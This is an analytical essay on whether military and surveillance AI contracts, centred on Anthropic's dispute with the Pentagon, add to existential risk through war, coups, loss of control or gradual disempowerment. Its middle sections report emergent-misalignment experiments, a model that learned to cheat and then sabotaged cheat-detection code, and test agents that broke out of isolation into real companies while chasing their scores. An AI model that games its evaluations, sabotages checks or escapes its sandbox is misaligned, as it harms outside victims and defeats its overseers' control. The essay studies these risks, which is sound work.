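US forces raided Venezuela on January 3, 2026 and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* repeats that report but quotes no official confirming it. The military clearly could have used Claude, because in late 2024 Anthropic had made the model available on a Palantir platform for secret work. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic denies that the question was a sign of disapproval.

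Nobody has said publicly what Claude did, if it did anything. It might have summarised documents or helped to choose targets. For comparison, Peter Asaro, co-founder of a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, pointed Scientific American to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly generated huge target lists for a human operator to approve.

Anthropic's most direct statement about the 2026 war with Iran is Amodei's "I don't know" about the strike on the schoolchildren, which neither confirms nor rules out the use of Claude. The *Washington Post*'s account of commanders' dependence on Claude suggests heavy use, but it is a press report and does not show that a model chose any particular target. This evidence does show that frontier models have probably reached real operations before outsiders could check how they perform there, but not that a model has brought a war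 closer to nuclear use.

### When would a war be an existential catastrophe?

Aguirre's upper estimate of seven billion deaths depends on nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests in countries that no bomb had hit. As Aguirre notes, even a country that destroyed all its enemy's weapons in a first strike would then face its own starving population. How bad the famine would be depends on how many cities burned, how much soot rose high enough to stay there, and how well governments shared out the remaining food.

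Seven billion deaths would leave more than a billion people, about as many as were alive in 1800. Even the war in Parfit's thought experiment, which kills 99% of humanity, would leave about 80 million. The famine would cause extinction only if it killed everyone, including people on remote islands with mild climates and good fishing.

Unrecoverable collapse seems more plausible than extinction, but the survivors would have books, seeds and vast amounts of refined metal, and they would know that an industrial society is possible. However, they would have less of the easily mined coal and oil that powered the first industrial revolution. Past collapses are a poor guide because they were regional, so people elsewhere kept the skills alive. Bostrom expects that people would rebuild, which seems reasonable, though nobody can be very confident about it.

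Autonomous weapons are even less likely to cause human extinction. Drones run out of power and don't spread from person to person like a disease. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* finds that drones could become a global catastrophic risk under certain conditions, such as drones that cost less than a dollar, defences that lag behind, and militaries that want swarms able to kill civilians. It concludes that drone swarms alone are still unlikely to be an existential risk.

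Even a terrible war would probably not kill enough people to be an existential catastrophe, but it would also determine who rules afterwards. If independent rival states are the main obstacle to a permanent tyranny, a war that removed them could lead to an unrecoverable dystopia with most of humanity still alive. A nuclear exchange is a poor way to conquer those states, since it would probably ruin the winner too. Aguirre observes that autonomous weapons would leave the conquered territory mostly undamaged and quickly habitable, which makes them much better suited to a government that wants to rule the world.

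## Effects on the risk of losing control of AI

In a loss of control, nobody is giving the orders, unlike when a government sends drones to conquer its neighbour. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, for example because humanity dies out.

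Only the strict kind of loss of control is an existential catastrophe. A contract might make such a catastrophe more likely by paying for faster development, provoking rival states, changing how a model behaves, or connecting it to things it can damage. It might also reduce the risk if the government brings security and oversight that companies lack.

### How much the Pentagon's money matters

Anthropic's July 2025 award had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That is about 0.15% of the company's annual revenue rate, which had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to an August Reuters report citing one source. The company's own figures are consistent with that rate. Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to about $68 billion a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

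The award was a larger share of revenue when Anthropic signed it, since $100 million is about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. Government work also grew quickly. The company's head of public sector said in its lawsuit over the supply chain risk designation that Pentagon contracts were expected to bring in more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue, and all government customers almost $500 million in 2026 (domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*). Even $500 million would be only about 1% of 2026 revenue if the fourth quarter matches the third.

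The government has much more influence over the other 99%. In the same case, Anthropic's finance chief said the government's actions could cost the company "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Most of that loss would come from customers outside the Pentagon. A company that would never change its safety rules for the contract itself might therefore change them to avoid a designation.

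Frontier companies also have stronger reasons to hurry than Pentagon money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and reports that the company says it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so losing $100 million a year would not noticeably slow it down.

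For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested about $55 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, up from roughly $225 million a year earlier, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones*. The request covers purchases, research, training and maintenance across several services, under an office called the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

Nearly all of this depended on a separate $350 billion package that Congress could pass by a simple majority through reconciliation. The package included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure (MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). In May, Edwards (2026) had reported a request of $29.5 billion for secure data centres and supercomputers, which may be part of the $46 billion (*Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*).

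Congress has not been generous so far. The House committee's bill gives the autonomous warfare group $1 billion and describes the reconciliation route as "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion for the group to the regular budget. Democrats then won both chambers in November 2026, and analysts think the reconciliation bill will probably not pass once the new Congress sits in January, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that without that bill "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast" (Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*). He may protect cheap autonomous weapons at the expense of costlier ones.

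Buying more drones would not make any AI system more likely to be misaligned, but it would give a misaligned system more weapons to seize. The government could use the supercomputers to train frontier models, possibly in secret. If Congress revives part of the request, the $46 billion for supercomputers deserves closer attention than the larger sum for drones.

### What a lead in the race is worth

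Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks AI could match human experts by about 2027 and then automate AI research, which would soon produce vastly superhuman systems. In his view, whoever has them first would gain an overwhelming military advantage. He argues that private companies guard their secrets too poorly to keep them from China, and he doesn't trust a start-up to manage such a technology. He therefore expects the US government to bring the leading companies into a single project, perhaps through something like defence contracts.

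His argument is partly that a lead improves safety by giving the leader time to be cautious. A leader who is two years ahead, rather than two months, can stop for six months to fix an alignment problem and still be ahead.

A national project allows more time for caution only if it increases the lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and a national project speeds up American development by another six months. If China doesn't react, the lead grows to a year. But if China starts its own project in response and gains nine months, the American lead shrinks to three months, and both countries reach dangerous systems sooner than they otherwise would have, with less time for caution and less alignment research to rely on.

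Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for racing undermines itself. If the winner would gain an overwhelming advantage, the losing side has a strong reason to start a war before it loses. Systems powerful enough to provide that advantage would also be powerful enough to escape their makers' control. Aschenbrenner could answer that China will race whatever the United States does, in which case restraint only gives up the lead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strongly China reacts to US actions, and neither side has good evidence on that.

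A congressional commission on China has endorsed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). Its 2024 proposal relied on procurement, asking for multiyear contracts with AI and data-centre companies and for the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue (Cowan, *The Soldier's Servant*). China would have good reason to respond to such contracts, but much less reason to respond to a licence that lets officers summarise documents with a chatbot, especially when Chinese officials can see the same company selling the same model to banks.

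### Deterring a race with sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, at the time. They expect rivals to notice such a project and treat it as a threat to their survival. They argue that each major power can already stop another from dominating the world with AI, first by hacking its training runs and, if that fails, by bombing its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from racing recklessly.

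Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, doubt that this would be stable. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but no visible event marks the point when a training run becomes a bid for world domination. A government that is unsure might strike too early and start a war, or strike too late to make a difference. Sabotage may also fail if the work is spread over many sites, or if the decisive advance is an idea that can be sent by email.

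Deterrence under the proposal depends on each side being able to see roughly what the other is doing, which classified contracts can prevent. A government that moves frontier training into secret facilities protects it from theft, but its rivals may then assume the worst. Buying access to a finished commercial model does not have this effect, because the training happens elsewhere and for other reasons.

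### Could military training make a model dangerous in general?

Some people fear that training a model to help kill enemies will make it more willing to harm people in general. A series of experiments has made this fear harder to dismiss as anthropomorphism.

In the first of these, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and less often on a broader set. The original GPT-4o gave none on the selected set.

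The comparison models are more informative for military training:

| Extra training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | About 20% |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Almost none |
| Secure code | None |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | Few, although the model refused less |

The first two models learned to write the same kind of code, but the assistant was deceiving someone in only one case. The model therefore seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant it was, as well as how to write bad code.

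Later work made the effect look more general, but also easier to prevent. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models, even very small ones, on bad medical advice and risky financial tips. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. At Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and in 12% of trials it then sabotaged research code meant to detect cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the cheating mostly no longer led to other bad behaviour.

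None of these experiments used military tasks. An officer who asks for a list of targets wants that list, so a model that supplies it isn't deceiving its user. The developer can also explain during training that the work is authorised, and the security-class result suggests that such an explanation would help. The last row of the table also suggests that a model could have the "minimal refusal rates" described in the Pentagon's draft clause without becoming hostile.

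But authorisation might not always be enough. Models learn from human writing, which treats shooting down a missile very differently from bombing a hospital. If training rewards a model for helping with acts that most of this writing condemns, the model may come to behave like the sort of character who does such things. A developer could test this by training three copies of a model, one on lawful targeting exercises, one on unlawful ones and one on ordinary logistics, and then asking all three about unrelated subjects. The test would cost very little compared with the contract. Until someone runs it and publishes the results, the fear remains a reasonable hypothesis.

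A bad result would also matter more if lessons from military use went back into the supplier's main model than if the altered model stayed inside the military. The contracts that The Intercept obtained mention refining frontier models, but not whether public versions would also change.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose website developers use to share models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

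Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic now warns investors that its models have taken "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". This warning is the first of 88 risk factors in its prospectus, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

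These incidents fall far short of strict loss of control because people contained all of them. They happened in testing and training, not in military use. But they show that agents can cause real damage while pursuing something as trivial as a test score, and that isolation can fail because someone set it up wrongly.

Stix and colleagues suggest judging a deployment by where and for what people use the system, what it could affect, and what it has permission to do. They class military use as high-stakes. A classified network has some advantages, since it has fewer connections to the outside world and everyone who uses it has passed a security check. But tampering with the systems inside it is more dangerous, and fewer people can notice when something goes wrong.

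Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. If an agent escaped from a classified network, the victim might be another secret programme or a foreign government, and neither would be likely to disclose the attack. If the supplier keeps no records, it can't search them for the cause. METR's report also let every other AI company learn from OpenAI's mistake, whereas a report on a classified incident might reach only a few hundred people.

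The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives a rough idea of how fast a military can remove a model it has come to rely on. In mid-June, about three and a half months after Hegseth announced the designation, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). It could presumably have moved faster in an emergency, with more disruption. But a commander who learned during a war that a model was behaving strangely would be under great pressure to keep using it.

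Stix and colleagues go further and argue that a serious threat is very likely to come eventually. They reason that armies and businesses will give AI more access because it is useful, and that nobody can guarantee misalignment or an ordinary malfunction will never happen. If the chance of a serious failure were a constant 1% each year, for example, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The argument depends on the annual chance not falling too quickly. If better engineering halved it every year, the total chance would stay below 2% over any period. A serious failure also might not be a strict loss of control, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely a strict loss of control is.

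### Security, expertise and the power to stop

Governments can also make AI easier to control. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may need their own government's help to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft would increase the risk of losing control because the thief could remove the model's safeguards, and the leading developer would lose the time it had hoped to spend on safety.

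Governments can also stop a company from offering a model, even without a contract. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both, and the department lifted the last restrictions on June 30, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time over its designation of the company, so friendly procurement can hardly explain the government's control over the models.

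The episode also shows why officials need expertise. Amazon researchers had reportedly got Fable to reveal software weaknesses by rephrasing a question, and took their finding to the White House. Dozens of security executives replied in an open letter that any model able to write secure code can do this. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained to Roytburg that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government judged the danger. OpenAI limited one of its own releases at the government's request, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026)).

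An order about who may use a finished model is also poorly suited to preventing loss of control. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, a model could escape or manipulate its overseers while the developer is still training it or using it internally. To prevent that, officials would have to know what is happening inside the company much earlier.

Contracts might reduce the risk of losing control of AI by teaching officials about it. The risk forecasts and simulated crises in the four suppliers' agreements could teach them more about loss of control than years of using a chatbot. This matters more when a government avoids regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that in September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But officials who learn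 about AI through procurement mostly learn what it can do for them, and some may conclude from the forecasts that they should get a dangerous model before anyone else does.

### A government project that could stop itself

Hastings-Woodhouse considers the most extreme form of state involvement, a single US project to build AI that matches humans at every mental task. She takes no position on whether the project should exist. The government might create it through a contract, because the Defense Production Act lets the government force companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. The government might also use the act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how far it could go without Congress or the courts.

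The project would need warning when it was in danger. She recommends that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set amount. When she wrote, OpenAI's policy called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. A tenfold increase in a year would trigger three rounds of tests under OpenAI's policy and one under each of the others.

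Urgent warnings need a faster route, which Hastings-Woodhouse would model on CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who think their leaders are ignoring a danger would have a separate channel, in which someone else argues their case so they can stay anonymous.

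Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints unless the developers could show that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models and any increase in what models are allowed to do.

These powers go well beyond what anyone outside a frontier company has today. A single project would also end the race between American companies, which is one of the main reasons they give for not slowing down. But it would put the strongest AI in very few hands, which creates a danger of a coup. Its founders would also probably have created it to beat China, so a board that recommended stopping would be telling the president to give up the project's purpose.

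Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to decide in advance that they will give up the race if they can't build the technology safely. A pause in one country would not stop the others, so she also wants the project to develop ways to check whether states are keeping an agreement to limit AI, possibly with controls built into the chips. If such checks worked, the United States could stop without taking China's word that it had stopped too.

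## Whether these issues are separate from existential risk

A military or surveillance contract could contribute to an existential catastrophe through a coup, a permanent surveillance state, a war or a loss of control. But some people who worry a great deal about AI, and some who worry a great deal about war and spying, think existential risk is a separate subject. They may mean any of four things:

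- The conceptual claim is that wrongful killing and spying are grave, but neither permanent nor global.
- The causal claim is that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be dangerous whether or not an army had bought it.
- The attention claim is that talk of existential risk distracts people from harm that AI is already doing.
- The political claim is that tying AI safety to fights over war and surveillance costs it allies.

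Someone can easily hold one of these and reject the others, and each needs different evidence.

### Grave harms that end

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, said on CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of the harm AI does today, and that hers are not "existentially serious" (quoted in Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*).

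Sceptics of existential risk draw the same line. The commentator Internet of Bugs, in *Anthropic vs Pentagon*, calls the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon "incredibly dangerous" but not existential, because the problem is humans using AI against other humans. In *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, Marcus reprints the views of Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan thinks it "ludicrous" to consider any current language model for a fully lethal autonomous weapon, but doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction.

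The direct harms of military and surveillance AI are conceptually separate from existential risk. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and a wrongful air strike or an illegal wiretap falls far short of even that.

A contract may have effects beyond the harm that people first notice. Suppose a police force buys software to track a few hundred union leaders. The tracking may stop after a year, but the software and the linked databases could still be there when a president who wants to cancel an election takes office. Describing the original harm as "local" is accurate but leaves out what the president could do with the software.

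The claim also depends on how "existential risk" is defined. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) proposes using the term mainly for extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction. Under that definition, even a permanent world dictatorship would not count, so a surveillance contract could hardly ever be an existential risk. It could be one under Ord's broader definition, which would include such a dictatorship. Two people may therefore agree about everything a contract will do and still disagree about whether it is an existential risk.

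### Would a superintelligence need an army's help?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made misalignment its top priority for longer than almost anyone. In a discussion of *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd summarises its position as that people will build better-than-human AI that pursues goals on its own, that those goals won't match human goals closely enough, and that the result will be "Doom of some sort". He adds that, in this view, how the AI takes over "doesn't matter".

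MIRI's Nate Soares argues that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence once it exists, and he wants a global ban on advanced AI research, according to a 2025 Politico article quoted on the *Nate Soares* page of Kris Yotam's wiki. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, predicts that strong AI systems will fall well outside the human range of ability, partly because connecting ten times as many chips is easier than enlarging the human brain, whose size is limited by the birth canal. An AI that capable without access to military drones could presumably hack into some or persuade people to build them.

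The strength of this causal claim depends on how likely the AI would be to take over on its own. If a misaligned superintelligence would succeed over 99% of the time without military access, a contract can add less than one percentage point. If it would succeed only 30% of the time, a contract could add up to 70 points. The claim is most convincing for systems vastly smarter than people, and much less so for the flawed but capable agents that armies might use before such systems exist. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar point in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He treats three cases as very different threats: a misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas, one that a company has deployed to a million people, and one deployed throughout a major military.

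The causal claim also doesn't cover what happens if alignment succeeds. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment fails and humanity loses control regardless of what armies have bought. In the other 40% of cases, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that someone uses obedient AI to set up a permanent dictatorship. The chance of existential catastrophe from dictatorship is then 4% (0.4 × 0.1). With the same one-in-ten assumption, someone who thinks alignment has a 95% chance of failing would put it at 0.5%. Pessimists about alignment so have a good reason to care less about contracts, but not to treat the risk as zero. The question of who should steer a superintelligence if alignment were solved comes up in an interview with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

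Soares saw a connection between alignment and the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI 157 Burn the Boats* that, according to Soares, one requirement for survival is that "no one stops you from saving the world". Even if alignment turns out to be easy, researchers still have to be allowed to do it. On this view, a government's power to ruin a company for refusing its terms is relevant to existential risk, even though the weapons may not be.

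### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The claim that hypothetical risks draw attention away from current ones comes mostly from people who work on the harm AI does now. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, and her colleagues argue that a focus on hypothetical AI-made weapons has crowded out discussion of the surveillance and targeting systems armies already use. Khlaaf worked on safety at OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. The AI Now Institute introduces an interview with her by noting that companies that once seemed to champion safety now sell to the military.

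The fullest version is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch. It objects to the arithmetic behind longtermism, in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a nearly endless number of future people, outweighs any violation of the rights of people alive today. The paper argues that this makes cooperation between the two camps impossible, because one camp's method will always override the other's concerns. It also points to funding, such as the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research.

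Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in premises to test it. Talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, and turn both companies' messages and politicians' bills towards the future. These effects are then supposed to distract people from present harm. They find the causal links unproven. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, for example, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of problem. (One of the paper's writers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.)

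*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) addresses part of this question with three online experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom, which had 10,800 participants according to Hoes. Messages about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which remained their greater worry. In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Mowshowitz takes these results as support for his view that one worry about AI rarely drives out another.

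The experiments are good evidence about individual opinions, but a person can easily worry about two problems at once, while foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, concludes that the finding counts against a simple theory of individual distraction but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Settling that would require finding out where the $336 million would otherwise have gone. If it would have gone to malaria nets, for example, digital-rights groups lost no funding to it.

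Military contracts are also unusual because the same contract can both cause harm now and create a possible route to existential catastrophe. A lawyer who gets the Pentagon to accept a tighter clause on purchased data helps protect people's privacy this year and may also make a future coup slightly harder. By contrast, work on biased hiring software overlaps much less with work on alignment.

AlgorithmWatch rejects the idea that the issues are separate. Loi and colleagues describe a chain from human rights violations to democratic erosion, failed coordination, and finally an inability to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilization as misalignment, and they object to how little attention longtermists give it.

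### The price of picking this fight

The political claim is about what people should campaign on, so it could be true even if contracts and existential risk are closely connected. Amodei gives some of the reasoning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he says he thinks sensational voices took over the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and that the backlash left the issue "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". If talk of extinction could polarize the issue, adding war and domestic spying, which already divide voters by party, might make it worse. But he was describing a backlash against exaggerated warnings, not against opposition to military contracts. A month after he published the essay, his company was in a public dispute with the Pentagon.

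Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had spent years calling for more government oversight of frontier AI, and people called him a hypocrite when he took Anthropic's side. Wiblin (2026) answers that the supply chain risk label could destroy the company and set a precedent for the government to dictate how private firms operate. Someone can consistently want safety inspections and oppose punishing a supplier for turning down contract terms, though explaining this takes longer than making the accusation.

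In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon isn't the one he would have picked. But he doesn't want the government to destroy the company he considers the most safety-conscious, because he thinks it will probably do much of the alignment research that happens before superintelligence.

On the other hand, these fights can attract people who are put off by talk of extinction. Shanahan doubts that AI will cause extinction, but he supports keeping language models out of fully lethal weapons. Some of them would not want to ally with people who worry about extinction, though. Internet of Bugs accuses "AI Doomers" of changing the subject from an urgent problem to science fiction.

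Nobody seems to have measured whether the allies gained outnumber the allies lost. A version of the Hoes and Gilardi experiment could do so by asking some participants to support AI safety rules on their own and others to support the same rules alongside limits on military AI. Even untested, the political claim is a reason for campaigners to think about wording and for funders to pay separate organisations to work on each issue, but it is not evidence about how dangerous a contract is.

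### Ordinary harms that add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the conceptual claim's assumption that a harm must be enormous to matter for existential risk. She distinguishes two ways an existential catastrophe could happen. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligence causes it through a sudden, large-scale event. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

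She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and democracies watch their citizens much as autocracies do. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, old disinformation fuels riots, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

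Surveillance contributes to the damage in this scenario by destroying trust. Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which governments watch people more closely, people resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Military AI can contribute to a similar loop between rival states. A contract could therefore add to existential risk without putting a dictator in power or making any AI system misaligned.

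Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity recovered when past civilizations collapsed. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. She explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy recovered from COVID-19, and help can also travel through the connections that spread a shock.

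She also considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that its complexity is realistic and that monitoring could find early warning signs. Monitoring may one day do so, but a funder can't yet use the model to judge which of two surveillance contracts matters more. She compares the build-up of harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which is minor, and on that comparison almost everything a government buys adds a little to the risk.

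In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue more modestly that present AI harms can make other existential risks worse, for instance by leaving societies less able to deal with them. They call their work a first step and suggest estimating how likely the different connections are.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raises a more basic objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that in scenarios like Kasirzadeh's every feedback loop makes things worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening and organise, strike, vote and sue. He therefore thinks a steady decline into catastrophe without serious opposition is unlikely, though he still sees danger, because fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval. The user and employee protests that preceded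 OpenAI's decision to add clauses to its Pentagon deal are a small example of such opposition.

Jedlička's objection is weakest for government contracts, though, because some of them are for tools that suppress opposition. In China, for example, police purchases of facial recognition seem to have weakened the kind of resistance he is counting on.

### Losing influence without a coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe another slow route, which they call gradual disempowerment. AI systems take over more and more of the work people do in the economy, culture and government, because they do it better or more cheaply. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and voters. If that need disappears, they might stop serving human interests, even if nobody plans a coup and no AI system tries to seize power. Aligning each system with its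 user would not be enough to prevent this, and the loss could be permanent.

A contract to automate a tax office or an army would contribute to this route even if the officials who signed it were honest, because it would make the state depend a little less on people who can refuse to cooperate.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, is not convinced that gradual disempowerment is a distinct danger. In rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in charge. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax the proceeds. He also finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that all humans losing power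 despite successful alignment is one-tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Defenders of the argument reply that holding office is not the same as holding power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has very little say over them. English kings did not lose their power through a series of small conveniences, since Parliament fought a war against Charles I and had him executed. But the monarchy shows that an institution can keep its ceremonies long after others have started making its decisions.

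Davidson's other main objection is that a slow process gives people time to respond, with help from capable AI. This is a good reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment than about a sudden coup, as long as people keep the means to respond. A city that replaces its payroll clerks with software can hire clerks again, but a country that has replaced its soldiers with machines under one person's command might not be able to reverse the change.

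Even if Davidson is right on every point, his objection changes only what to call the danger and perhaps how fast it arrives. It does not show that the contracts are separate from existential risk, because if the convincing scenarios end with a few people taking power and keeping it, the result is an unrecoverable dystopia.

### Find the step that makes it permanent

To apply this to a particular contract, an analyst can write out, step by step, how it could lead to the worst outcome. The analyst can then identify the step at which the harm becomes permanent, meaning that nobody would be left who could realistically reverse it, and ask whether the contract makes that step more likely.

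| Purchase | Step at which the harm becomes permanent | Does the contract change that step? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for drafting memos | Hard to name one | Not in any obvious way |
| Police database like the one in Hesse | No court, election or later government can shut it down | Only if officials can also use it against judges, opponents or voters |
| Software that recommends targets | A war destroys civilization beyond repair, or removes every state that could resist a tyranny | Hardly at all in a fight with a small militia, but possibly in a crisis between nuclear powers |
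| Obedient machines that replace most soldiers | The ruler no longer needs anyone who could refuse an order | Yes, if one office controls them |
| AI agents with wide access to military networks | People can no longer shut the agents down | Yes, if the access helps the agents to resist or survive a shutdown |

An accumulative risk may have no single step of this kind. In that case, it helps to ask who would normally repair the damage, such as judges, journalists, opposition parties or foreign governments, and whether the contract makes their work harder. For the long-run future, a contract that disables a court is much more worrying than one that harms far more people but leaves all of these groups able to act.

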